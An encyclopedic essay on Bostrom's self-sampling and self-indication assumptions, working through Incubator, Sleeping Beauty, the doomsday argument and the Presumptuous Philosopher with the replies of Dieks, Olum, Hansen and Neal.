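# Bostrom's Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions and the Presumptuous Philosopher

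## The two assumptions and a coin-toss example

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are two principles of anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may infer from their existence and their position among all observers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both principles in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), where he adopted SSA as a working rule and rejected SIA. SSA leads to the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity is likely to end sooner than we would otherwise think. SIA cancels that argument, but it also seems to let a philosopher settle a question of cosmology without an experiment, as in Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher example. The two principles can give different probabilities even for a single coin toss.

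A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the credence a person gives it before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior probability is the credence afterwards. Bayes's rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. When two hypotheses compete, the evidence favours whichever made it more probable. Evidence that was equally probable on both leaves their relative standing where it was.

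An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because someone had to exist, suitably placed, to have the evidence. Bostrom introduces the idea with Arthur Eddington's example of an ordinary selection effect: if a net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of a hundred longer fish is no evidence about whether there are smaller ones. Our own existence can limit our evidence in a similar way. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who asks how easily it evolves will have originated on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth therefore does not favor the hypothesis that it is common on similar planets over the hypothesis that it is rare, provided that both hypotheses make it likely to arise somewhere.

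### The self-sampling assumption

SSA is the rule that, under such conditions, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself for this purpose. It is hard to decide who belongs in it, but the simplest cases do not depend on the answer.

One of these is Dungeon, in which the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and every prisoner knows this. You are in one of the cells and cannot see its colour. Under SSA, your credence that it is blue should be 0.9, the fraction of observers who are in blue cells, and most people Bostrom asked agreed.

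Bostrom also defends SSA in terms of bets. If all the prisoners follow SSA and bet on blue, ninety of them win, whereas if they guess by tossing coins, about fifty do. This is not enough by itself, because a rule that told each prisoner by name which colour to bet on could make all one hundred win. However, no prisoner has the information to pick that rule out from the many similar rules that do badly, while they all know the proportion of blue cells. A better argument uses the odds they would accept. Suppose every prisoner has a credence of 0.8 in blue, and so considers 80 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the cell is blue. A bookmaker who buys one ticket from each prisoner spends £80 and collects £90. If their credence is 0.95, the bookmaker sells them the tickets instead, takes in £95 and pays out £90. The certain profit disappears only at a credence of 0.9. The group's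 certain loss does not quite show that any one prisoner is mistaken, but Bostrom adds that a single prisoner who went through the experiment many times, betting at any other odds, would also expect to lose to a shrewd opponent.

The reasoning in Dungeon doesn't depend on how the prisoners got into their cells. They may have drawn lots or been there since the beginning of the universe. Similarly, SSA prescribes conditional credences, that is, how confident I should be that I am a certain kind of observer, given that the world is a certain way. It doesn't assume that a lottery assigned souls to bodies, and in the chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* Bostrom rejects any "time-travelling stochastic stork". Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, make the same point with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with a prize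 behind one of three doors. A contestant may give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone chose the door at random.

### Freak observers

Bostrom's main reason for wanting such a rule comes from cosmology, and he sets out the argument most fully in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002). Black holes emit radiation at random, so any given black hole has a minute but non-zero chance of emitting any physical object, including a human brain having any possible experience. Random motion in a cloud of gas could also produce such a brain. In a large enough universe, even events this improbable will happen, and the universe is infinite according to many current theories. If one of those theories is right, every possible human observation is made by someone somewhere. Most of the observers produced in these random ways, whom Bostrom calls freak observers, are under an illusion.

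Suppose two theories of such a universe disagree about the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The first puts it at about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, and the second at 3.1 kelvin. If the evidence is only that somebody observes 2.7, both theories give it a probability of practically 1, because the second universe also contains freak observers who see that value. By Bayes's rule, the measurement then favours neither theory. The same reasoning would make every other observation useless as evidence, in any science. Insisting that our observations are genuine does not help, because chance can produce not only a deluded brain but also a working instrument in an untypical patch of space.

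Bostrom's remedy is to state the evidence in full, as the fact that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin, and then use SSA to work out how probable that is on each theory. Nearly all observers who measure the radiation properly find 2.7 on the first theory, but only a tiny minority do on the second. If we reason as if we were a random sample of observers, our finding 2.7 is far more probable on the first theory, so the measurement supports that theory after all.

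A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepted this solution but disputed the general rule behind it, that one should always use the more specific statement of the evidence. The reviewer imagined a demographer who reads that three named film stars died in one week and estimates a death rate from the fact that three stars died. The reviewer argued that the names are irrelevant to the rate and that including them would wrongly block the calculation. The example is weak because a higher death rate makes those three people more likely to die in a given week.

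A more serious objection is that the freak observers may not call for SSA in particular. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, grants only that the problem "might appear" to force SSA on us, and proposes a different rule. Your evidence under this rule is that someone exists with exactly your memories, but not the further fact that this someone is you. In a universe of moderate size, the existence of such a person is improbable enough to discriminate between theories. But in a universe so vast that every possible set of memories is bound to occur, it has a probability of 1 on every theory, and the original difficulty returns. The infinite case therefore still seems to need some rule about which observer one is likely to be, whether or not that rule is exactly SSA.

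A coin toss can illustrate the cosmological inference on a small scale. A fair coin determines which of two groups of three people is created, with each person in a separate room. In the first group, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. In the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You look in a mirror and see that your beard is black. Under SSA, the probability of seeing this was 2/3 with the first group and 1/3 with the second, so your credence in the first group should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. SIA doesn't change this result because both outcomes create three people, and SIA matters only when the number of observers is uncertain.

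### The self-indication assumption

SIA is the principle that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist over hypotheses on which fewer do, other things equal. The thought behind it is that a world with more observers offers more places that you might have filled, so your existence was more probable there. In its exact form the principle makes the boost proportional to the number of observers n:

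$$P(n \text{ observers} \mid \text{I exist}) \propto n \times P(n \text{ observers})$$

The probability on the right is the one you would have assigned without considering your own existence. If two hypotheses are otherwise equally probable, the one with twice as many observers thus gets twice the credence. Bostrom states the formula for cases where the number of observers has a finite upper limit, which keeps the probabilities well defined.

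The meaning of "SIA" has since shifted slightly. Bostrom's SIA is an addition to SSA: SIA determines the probability of each world, and SSA then determines the probability of each position within a world. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses "SIA" for the two together and notes that this has become the common usage. In that sense, SIA means reasoning as if you were a random sample from all the observers who might exist for all you know, whereas under SSA the sample comes only from those who exist in the actual world.

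### Incubator

Bostrom's thought experiment Incubator shows how the two assumptions differ. In an otherwise empty world, a machine that does not count as an observer tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls heads, the machine creates two rooms, one containing a black-bearded man and the other a white-bearded man. If it falls tails, the machine creates one room containing a black-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and each man knows all of this except the result of the toss and the colour of his own beard. If you find yourself in one of these rooms, what should your credence in tails be, and what should it become when the light comes on and you see that your beard is black?

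The naive model gives 1/2 both times, because the coin was fair, you would find yourself in a room either way, and a black beard is compatible with both results.

With SSA alone the first answer is still 1/2, because nothing has yet happened to disturb the known chance of the coin. The black beard does make a difference. On tails the only man there is has a black beard, so the probability of seeing one was 1. On heads one man in two has a black beard, and by SSA the probability was 1/2. Bayes's rule gives

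$$P(\text{tails} \mid \text{black}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

Adding SIA changes the starting point. Heads creates two observers and tails one, so heads deserves twice the credence, and before the light comes on you should give 2/3 to heads and 1/3 to tails. The likelihoods are the same as before:

$$P(\text{tails} \mid \text{black}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac13}{1 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23} = \frac12$$

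(Bostrom's printed explanation exchanges heads and tails in places, but his final answers agree with these.)

| Model | Credence in tails, in the dark | Credence in tails, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Bostrom argues that the naive model is incoherent, whatever one thinks of the other two. While it is dark you know that a white beard would prove heads, since tails creates no white-bearded man. If one possible discovery would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it. Otherwise you could expect to become more confident of heads merely by looking. In symbols, your credence in heads in the dark has to equal

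$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{black})\,P(\text{black}) + P(\text{heads} \mid \text{white})\,P(\text{white})$$

The naive model sets the credence in heads at 1/2 given a black beard and at 1 given a white beard. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each beard color, is 1/2 only if the probability of a white beard is zero. But a man in the dark has no reason to rule out a white beard, since one of the two men has one if the coin lands heads.

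This argument shows that the man cannot answer 1/2 both in the dark and in the light, but it leaves open which answer to give up. SSA keeps the 1/2 in the dark, and SIA keeps the 1/2 in the light. Under both, seeing that the beard is black doubles the odds on tails. They differ over whether a man who knows only that he exists already has evidence for heads. The gap between them grows with the number of men heads would create. If heads created a million men, a man in the dark who accepted SIA would be all but certain of heads, while one who relied on SSA alone would stay at 1/2. Bostrom takes the SSA answers as his working assumption and revises them later in the book.

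### Sleeping Beauty

As Armstrong points out, Incubator is a variant of the better-known Sleeping Beauty problem, with men in place of awakenings. In the version that Elga (2000) made famous in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, researchers put Beauty to sleep and wake her once, on Monday, if a fair coin lands heads, and twice, on Monday and Tuesday, if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each awakening. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. SSA, applied to Beauty's awakenings, gives the halfer answer, and SIA gives the thirder answer. Tails produces the two awakenings here, whereas heads produced the two men in Incubator.

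Elga's argument for 1/3 starts with what Beauty should think if someone tells her that it is Monday. The researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so it may still be untossed, and her credence that a fair coin will land heads ought to be 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday, which is as probable as tails-and-Tuesday because she cannot tell those two awakenings apart. The three possibilities are equally probable, so each gets 1/3. A halfer who treats Beauty's two tails awakenings as equally likely must raise the probability of heads to 2/3 on hearing that it is Monday, just as SSA gives 2/3 to tails after the black beard. The halfer must do this even if nobody has yet tossed the fair coin. Thirders face a difficulty too, as Elga concedes, because Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has learned nothing that rules out a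 possible world and could have predicted the drop on Sunday.

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, came to think both answers were mistaken, and the dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2, arguing that Beauty's waking has a probability of 1 on either result, so Bayes's rule leaves the prior unchanged. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 by imagining an outsider who meets Beauty awake. Her being awake at that moment was not certain, so he lowers his own credence in heads to 1/3. The halfers' appeal to Beauty's credence on Sunday does not apply to Incubator, because the men there did not exist before the toss and have no earlier credence to keep.

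## The doomsday argument and the case for self-indication

The idea behind SIA first appeared as an answer to the doomsday argument, which applies SSA to the whole of human history. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989. It starts from your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births. People alive at the start of the 21st century have a birth rank of about 60 billion. That rank is fairly typical if humanity dies out soon, but very early if trillions of people are still to come. Carter and Leslie took this as evidence that humanity will die out soon.

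### The calculation

In the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom reduces the future to two possibilities: either 200 billion humans will ever have lived, or 200 trillion. Suppose the two totals seem equally probable to you before you think about your birth rank. By SSA, you should reason as if you were equally likely to have any rank from first to last. The probability of having exactly your rank is therefore 1 in 200 billion with the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion with the larger. If S is the smaller total and R is your rank, Bayes's rule gives

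$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \frac{1}{2\times 10^{11}}}{\tfrac12 \times \frac{1}{2\times 10^{11}} + \tfrac12 \times \frac{1}{2\times 10^{14}}} = \frac{1000}{1001}$$

or about 99.9 per cent. Your rank multiplies the odds on the smaller total by a thousand, whatever they were to begin with. Bostrom starts with only 5 per cent for the smaller total and still ends at 98 per cent. Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone who was extremely confident of a long future can remain fairly confident of it. With these totals, though, that requires a prior for early extinction well below one in a thousand.

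Bostrom compares the doomsday argument to drawing a ball from an urn. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and a coin toss decides which one you draw from. If you draw ball number 7, you should be 99.999 per cent sure that you drew from the urn with ten balls. The argument treats your birth rank like the number on the ball.

We are uncertain among far more than two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, and this weakens the alarming conclusion. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz gives equal prior probability to every total from 1 to 10<sup>100</sup>. Learning your birth rank then makes the probability of each total inversely proportional to its size. But large totals so outnumber small ones that we are still much more likely to be in the first half of humanity than in the second. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) tried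 priors proportional to N<sup>−s</sup>, where N is the total. The argument changed the expectation from a long future to a short one only when s was between about 1 and 2.

But the puzzle also arises without the simplification, in cases with only two possibilities. Schwarz imagines a device that will either destroy humanity or ensure its survival for millions of years, depending on whether an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. The doomsday argument implies that we should be nearly certain the digit is even. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a nuclear device destroys the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If 200 billion people ever live in the event of doom and 200 trillion otherwise, the doomsday argument would raise the probability of a 47 from 2 per cent to about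 95 per cent. It is very hard to believe that we can learn so much about a future draw from our early position in human history.

### The cancellation

SIA removes the shift. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so under SIA your existence multiplies the credences in the two totals by 1 and 1000. Your birth rank then multiplies them by 1000 and 1. (For simplicity, this assumes that humans are the only observers.)

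| Stage | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering that you exist | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After considering that you exist | 1/1001 | 1000/1001 |
| After considering your birth rank | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The cancellation does not depend on these numbers. For any total N at least as large as your birth rank, SIA multiplies the prior by N and learning your rank multiplies it by 1/N, so you end with the credences you would have had without either argument.

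Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the doomsday argument in 1992, though Bostrom and Ćirković write in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that he did so "not very transparently". Kopf and colleagues were the first to show that the two effects cancel exactly. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock independently found the same result in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They agree with the doomsday argument that living *now* favours an early end, but add that living at all favours a late one.

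Kopf and colleagues illustrated the result with two roads, one with few houses and one with many. If you pick a house at random from both roads, it is probably on the one with more houses. If it then turns out to be the fifth house from the north end, the roads become equally probable, because each has only one such house. They did not think this refuted the doomsday argument. If your prior is for a history that already includes you, you do need to correct it for your birth rank. The correction is unnecessary if your prior is for a history of a certain length, whether or not it includes you, and they thought this kind of prior more basic.

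Leslie had already considered this objection and rejected it. A lottery ticket can be evidence that many tickets were sold, but only because its holder would have existed without one. Leslie thought it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". Both sides therefore accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether your existence could be more or less probable.

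### Dieks's alternative to SIA

Dieks's position differs from SIA, although other writers often treat the two as the same. For instance, Monton (2002) calls the cancellation "Dieks's reply" in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* and says it relies on SIA. But Dieks (2007) argues in *Reasoning about the future* that the doomsday shift disappears without SIA, because our ordinary probabilities already reflect our place in history.

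If astronomers estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, we can use their figure to predict our own future only because we know that we live now, before the possible impact. On this view, the even odds in the doomsday calculation are the odds for someone who already knows the date, and applying Bayes's rule to the birth rank counts the same information twice. If you forgot the date, you might be living at any point in a long history, so your credences ought to change, in the example to 1/1001 and 1000/1001. Learning the date again would return both to 1/2.

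These are the numbers in the table above, but Dieks derives them differently. A defender of SIA starts with credences that ignore your existence, then treats your existence as evidence for a larger population. Dieks starts with the credences of a person who knows the date and works out what that person should believe after forgetting it. He never counts the bare fact of existing as evidence, so one can accept his answer to the doomsday argument without accepting SIA as a general rule. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), an earlier version of the paper, Dieks calls the argument "formally valid, but ineffective". It correctly relates the credences before and after one learns the date, but only experience can supply their values.

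*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except SIA must accept the doomsday argument, because if a larger population does not make your existence more probable, finding yourself early can only favour a smaller one. This assumes that you were undecided between the totals before you considered your rank, which Dieks denies. The denial is convincing for the random number generator. The 2 per cent chance of a 47 is the right credence for people who know that the draw is still to come, and living early gives them no reason to change it. Incubator is harder, because the coin lands before either man exists. Knowing that the coin was fair does not tell us whether a man's credence should be 1/2 while he is in the dark or after he has seen his beard.

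### God's Coin Toss

SIA needs independent support because, as Bostrom points out, adopting it merely to escape the doomsday argument would beg the question. Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) gave the most detailed early defence, built around a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also used. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten.

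With SSA alone, your credence in heads is 1/2 before you see your room number. Seeing a number from 1 to 10 raises it to about 0.99, because you were certain to get such a number if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Olum argues that you should begin with a credence of about 0.99 in tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to believe in tails and only ten would be right to believe in heads. (The preprint mistakenly has "heads" instead of "tails" here.) Seeing the low number then lowers your credence in tails to 1/2. If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that, before you saw your number, you were probably in the larger one. Olum proposes treating two possible groups the same way.

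He tests it with an experiment on people who already exist. A large pool of subjects sit in separate waiting rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use ten of them or a thousand. Under the random protocol, she picks them all at random from the pool. Under the guaranteed protocol, she always takes you, adds nine or 999 others, and assigns the rooms at random.

| Protocol | Credence in heads, before seeing the room number | Credence in heads, after seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
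|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/101 | 1/2 |
| Guaranteed | 1/2 | 100/101 |

Neither row is controversial. Under the random protocol, you were a hundred times more likely to take part if the coin landed tails, so taking part is evidence for tails. Under the guaranteed protocol, you knew you would take part, so you learn nothing until you see the number. The question is which protocol God's Coin Toss resembles.

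Olum chooses the random protocol mainly because it treats all the participants alike, so that everyone who ends up in a room can reason in the same way. Under the guaranteed protocol, at most ten people, including you, can reason as someone who was promised a place. If the coin lands tails, the other 990 must have started with different information. God's Coin Toss has no such favoured group. This is a good argument against the guaranteed protocol as a model, but not yet against SSA, since all thousand people can follow SSA and give heads a credence of 1/2 in the dark. Olum still has to show that anyone who does this is tacitly assuming a guarantee.

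He also objects to a sudden jump in the credences. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number N, which you know. If N is zero, your existence proves tails. If N is one, SSA puts the probability of heads at 1/2, and it stays there however large N becomes. Under SIA the probability of heads in the dark is

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{I exist}) = \frac{N}{N + 10^{10}}$$

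which falls smoothly towards zero as N does. The jump certainly looks odd, but Bostrom can explain it. In his view, your existence counts against a hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers at all, and has no further bearing on how many there are. A change from no observers to one is then the only change that matters, so the jump is a consequence of his position and not a separate difficulty for it.

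Repeating the toss causes more trouble for Leslie and Bostrom. If God tosses the coin many times, ten people will occupy the first ten rooms each time, whichever way the coin lands. About half of the people with low room numbers will be in groups created by heads, and any who bet on heads at odds of a hundred to one will lose heavily on average. Leslie agrees that the doomsday reasoning fails in this case, and accepts that the right credence for a single toss is different. Olum finds it strange that a probability should differ so much from the odds at which a person ought to bet. Bostrom cannot easily dismiss this point, since he defended SSA in Dungeon partly by imagining a prisoner who went through the experiment many times.

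Olum adds that Leslie and Bostrom's probabilities depend on matters that ought to be irrelevant. If the coin is a quantum device and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, both results occur and both groups exist, so even supporters of the doomsday argument agree that it no longer applies. The risk of a disaster would then depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics, and also on what we know about extraterrestrials too distant ever to affect us. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies to the point about extraterrestrials by saying that these probabilities are credences, not physical chances. Distant observers don't affect what happens here, but beliefs about them can still be relevant to beliefs about our surroundings. This answers the charge of action at a distance, but it doesn't make the dependence more plausible in a case like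 a coin toss, where we already know the chance.

### Whether you could have failed to exist

In his direct reply to SIA, Bostrom defends restricting the sample to people who actually exist. He argues that the restriction is no coincidence, because "only actual observers actually view themselves as samples from anything at all".

He illustrates the reply with an angel who is waiting for news of the creation. A messenger picks one person at random from all possible people, checks whether God has created that person, and reports that God has. The report would be good evidence that God created many people, and Bostrom grants that the angel would be justified in using SIA. But the messenger could also have reported that the person did not exist, whereas you could never have learned that you did not exist.

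Olum had anticipated this argument. A subject in a numbered room under the random protocol also knows that she must be one of the people the experimenter chose, yet her selection is still evidence for tails. Olum says that God's Coin Toss is like the guaranteed protocol only if you exist necessarily, so that God had to create you whichever way the coin fell, but did not have to create the many other people he created if it fell tails.

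The fact that you could not have learned of your non-existence does not settle the matter. Suppose the experimenter puts the whole pool to sleep before she tosses the coin, and never wakes the people she does not need. Those people can never discover that they were passed over, but a subject who wakes up still has excellent evidence for tails. Bostrom could answer that the sleepers existed beforehand and could have considered their chances, whereas people whom God never creates have no such earlier point of view. This difference is real, and Leslie had it in mind when he objected to immaterial souls.

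On the other hand, Olum overstates what his opponents must assume. To keep a credence of 1/2 in the dark, you need only assume that your existence was equally probable on heads and tails, not that it was guaranteed. Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, explains that even this weaker assumption is a form of favouritism, because you cannot make it about everyone. The probabilities of existing, added up over every possible person, must equal the number of people God creates, which is ten on heads and a thousand on tails. If all possible people are on a par, each of them is a hundred times more likely to exist if the coin lands tails, so you can give your own existence the same probability either way only by treating yourself as an exception.

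Hansen therefore models existence as a contingent outcome, in a version of the doomsday argument where there will be either one trillion or two trillion people. Two independent chance events, each with even odds, determine how many people there will be and whether you are a possible person from the first trillion or the second. In one of the four equally probable combinations, you do not exist, because you belong to the second trillion and there is no second trillion. Since you do exist, you can rule that combination out. Two of the remaining three have the larger population, so its probability is now 2/3. If you then learn that you belong to the first trillion, you can rule out one more combination, and the probability returns to 1/2.

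Hansen criticises earlier models by the philosopher Darren Bradley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which your existence is in effect settled at the outset. On that assumption, learning that you are in the first trillion favours the smaller total. Hansen's model gives the same results as SSA and SIA together, so it multiplies the initial odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the numbers of people. Hansen accuses Dieks of overlooking the role of the initial odds and supposing that anyone who treats existence as evidence must make their credences proportional to the numbers of people alone.

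Hansen says that the lottery assigning you to a possible person is metaphysically implausible and serves only to represent what you should believe. To answer the objection that nobody can be ignorant of their own existence, Hansen imagines someone else who is initially ignorant of yours. This perfectly rational being exists necessarily, began with priors you approve of, and is certain to find out if you come into existence. Unless the being regards you as special, it will think the probability of your creation is proportional to the number of people each hypothesis predicts. On learning that you exist, it will therefore shift its credence towards hypotheses with more people. Hansen argues that if the being now has the same evidence as you, it would be rational for you to adopt its credences, which are the ones SIA prescribes.

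This being resembles Bostrom's angel, and he learns of your existence in a way that Bostrom already accepts as evidence that many people exist. Hansen excludes the case where the being is certain to hear about exactly one person, chosen at random from those created, since such news would not favour a large population. The thought experiment adds an offer to exchange credences, which presses Bostrom to explain why the same fact should count differently for the being and for you. Bostrom can still reply that the being was waiting for news of you in particular, whereas you came to ask about yourself only because you exist. Hansen also admits that the argument strictly covers only worlds that contain such a being, and leaves it to opponents to explain why our world should be different.

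### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal reaches nearly the same results without asking whether you might have failed to exist. He uses the rule he proposed for freak observers, full non-indexical conditioning, under which your evidence is that someone has exactly your memories, without the indexical information of who and when you are. If any one observer has a tiny probability ε of having those memories, the probability that at least one of n independent observers has them is

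$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon$$

as long as nε is small. Doubling the number of observers therefore roughly doubles the probability of the evidence, which is the boost that SIA prescribes.

The rule works only if the description of the evidence is detailed enough. In Neal's example, you are one of between 1 and 20 subjects in an experiment, with each number equally probable beforehand. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that somebody recorded this sequence, a group of twenty would be about seven times as probable as a group of one. But you were twenty times as likely to be recruited into the larger group, so the correct ratio is twenty to one. The rule gives the wrong ratio here because several subjects may easily get the same three tosses. A complete set of memories is so improbable that the chance of a duplicate is negligible,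 so using it as the evidence gives the correct ratio.

The rule also blocks the doomsday argument in a single step. Your memories include so much about the period you live in that practically nobody outside it could share them. The same number of people live in that period whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans ever live. Someone with your memories is therefore equally likely to exist on both hypotheses, so your credences don't change.

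Neal sees a further advantage in doing without a reference class. Under SSA alone, your conclusions can change with the class of observers you choose. If you add SIA, the choice no longer matters, as long as the class includes everyone who might have your evidence. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the class has C members, D of whom have the same evidence as you. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's prior by C and SSA multiplies it by D/C, so together they multiply it by D. Neal takes this as a sign that the two assumptions together are a roundabout way of stating a simpler principle.

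Neal's principle also has a weakness, because it leaves out the fact that these memories are yours even though he recommends it as a case of the general rule that you should use all the available evidence. He acknowledges that you might include that fact, and explores what follows if you do not. If you include it, you must still decide how probable it was that *you* would exist, which brings back the disagreement between Olum and Bostrom. You can avoid that question by leaving the fact out, but you will still favour a more populous universe whenever your memories do not reveal how many observers there are.

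## The Presumptuous Philosopher and the replies to it

Bostrom's main objection to SIA, set out in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, is a case in which nobody knows how many observers there are. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2, which both describe a finite universe. T1 implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers (10<sup>24</sup>), and T2 implies that it contains a trillion trillion trillion (10<sup>36</sup>). The theoretical considerations that ruled out every other theory don't favor either of these, so the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

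Bostrom concludes that we should reject SIA. Critics have challenged each of the three premises his argument needs: that SIA requires this confidence in T2, that nothing else the philosopher knows cancels it, and that it is unreasonable.

### How SIA produces the confidence

The two theories start with equal priors, and SIA multiplies each prior by the number of observers:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid \text{I exist})}{P(T_1 \mid \text{I exist})} = \frac{10^{36} \times \tfrac12}{10^{24} \times \tfrac12} = 10^{12}$$

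The philosopher's credence in T1 is therefore about one in a trillion. If the physicists' evidence had favoured T1 by a million to one, he would still favour T2 by a million to one. Bostrom makes a similar point with a version of Incubator in which a wheel of fortune replaces the coin. Heads has one chance in a thousand but would create a million people, while tails would create one. A man in the dark who accepts SIA should be about 99.9 per cent sure of heads, although nothing he knows or observes fits badly with tails.

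Bostrom then applies the same reasoning to a choice between a finite universe and an infinite one with infinitely many observers. However low the prior of the infinite universe, as long as it is above zero, SIA gives it a probability of 1. Bostrom objects that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle just by noticing that they exist. Bostrom and Ćirković write that most cosmologists probably believe the cosmos is infinite, so the problem is SIA's certainty rather than its conclusion. Bayes's rule cannot lower a probability of 1, so no later measurement could count against an infinite universe.

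Neal's rule avoids complete certainty because it stops favouring larger universes once they are almost sure to contain someone with your memories. But Neal estimates that this happens only after the odds reach about ten to the power of thirty billion.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* denies that anyone who accepts SIA must be so confident. Philosophers disagree about SIA, so nobody should be certain of it, and a person with doubts should take the experiment seriously. Suppose you give SIA a credence of 90 per cent and give the rest to a rule that leaves T1 and T2 equally probable. If you weight each rule's answer by your credence in that rule, your credence in T1 is about 5 per cent, and you would want to see the result. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't defend SIA, because the philosopher becomes reasonable only by doubting it.

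### Whether the doomsday argument cancels it

The doomsday shift cancels the boost from SIA when you know your birth rank. In the Presumptuous Philosopher case, the relevant rank is your position among all observers in the universe. You know roughly how many humans came before you, but not how many observers lived earlier on other planets. Bostrom explains that you can then use the doomsday argument only to infer what proportion of species die out early. You are more likely to find yourself early in your species if long-lived species are rare. This is not evidence about the total number of species, so it cannot favour T1 over T2.

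Monton agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher's position is "completely unreasonable", but he tries to save SIA by restoring the cancellation. He replaces birth rank with any property that you know you have and that the same number of observers would have on either theory. His example is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute in April 2002. Under SSA, the probability that you are the person with this property is 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> on T1 and 1 in 10<sup>36</sup> on T2, which exactly reverses the shift towards T2. Bradley (2005) defends Bostrom in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, arguing that Monton's property contains implicit knowledge of birth rank and that this knowledge produces the cancellation.

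Monton's assumption of equal numbers is also doubtful. If T2 describes the same kind of universe as T1 but a trillion times larger, there are a trillion times as many chances for a street, a house and a man to match his description. Neal makes this point about galaxies, arguing that surroundings that look like ours are more likely to exist somewhere in a large universe than in a small one. Monton can keep the numbers equal only by assuming that this very region exists on both theories. But a supporter of SIA thinks that its existence, with us in it, is already evidence for the larger universe.

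### A lower prior for larger universes

Olum suggests that the physicists may be wrong to give the theories equal priors. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should be inversely proportional to the size of the universe it proposes. T2 would then start out a trillion times less probable than T1, SIA would make them equally probable, and the experiment would have to decide between them.

He supports this with an analogy. A stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten dollars tomorrow. You refuse, so if you want to maximise your expected winnings, you must think the chance of being paid is below 10 per cent. It would be strange to put it below one in a million, since people who say such things are sometimes honest. If the stranger promises ten million dollars instead, you still refuse, which implies that you now put the chance below one in ten million. Unless your trust falls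 at least as fast as the promised sum rises, a large enough promise will persuade you to hand over the dollar.

Olum also imagines holding a crank theory on which every planet has 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>. Under SIA, the theory would be very probable unless its prior were even smaller than that. Anyone who accepts SIA therefore seems to need some such penalty on priors, since otherwise people could make any theory probable by adding enough observers to it.

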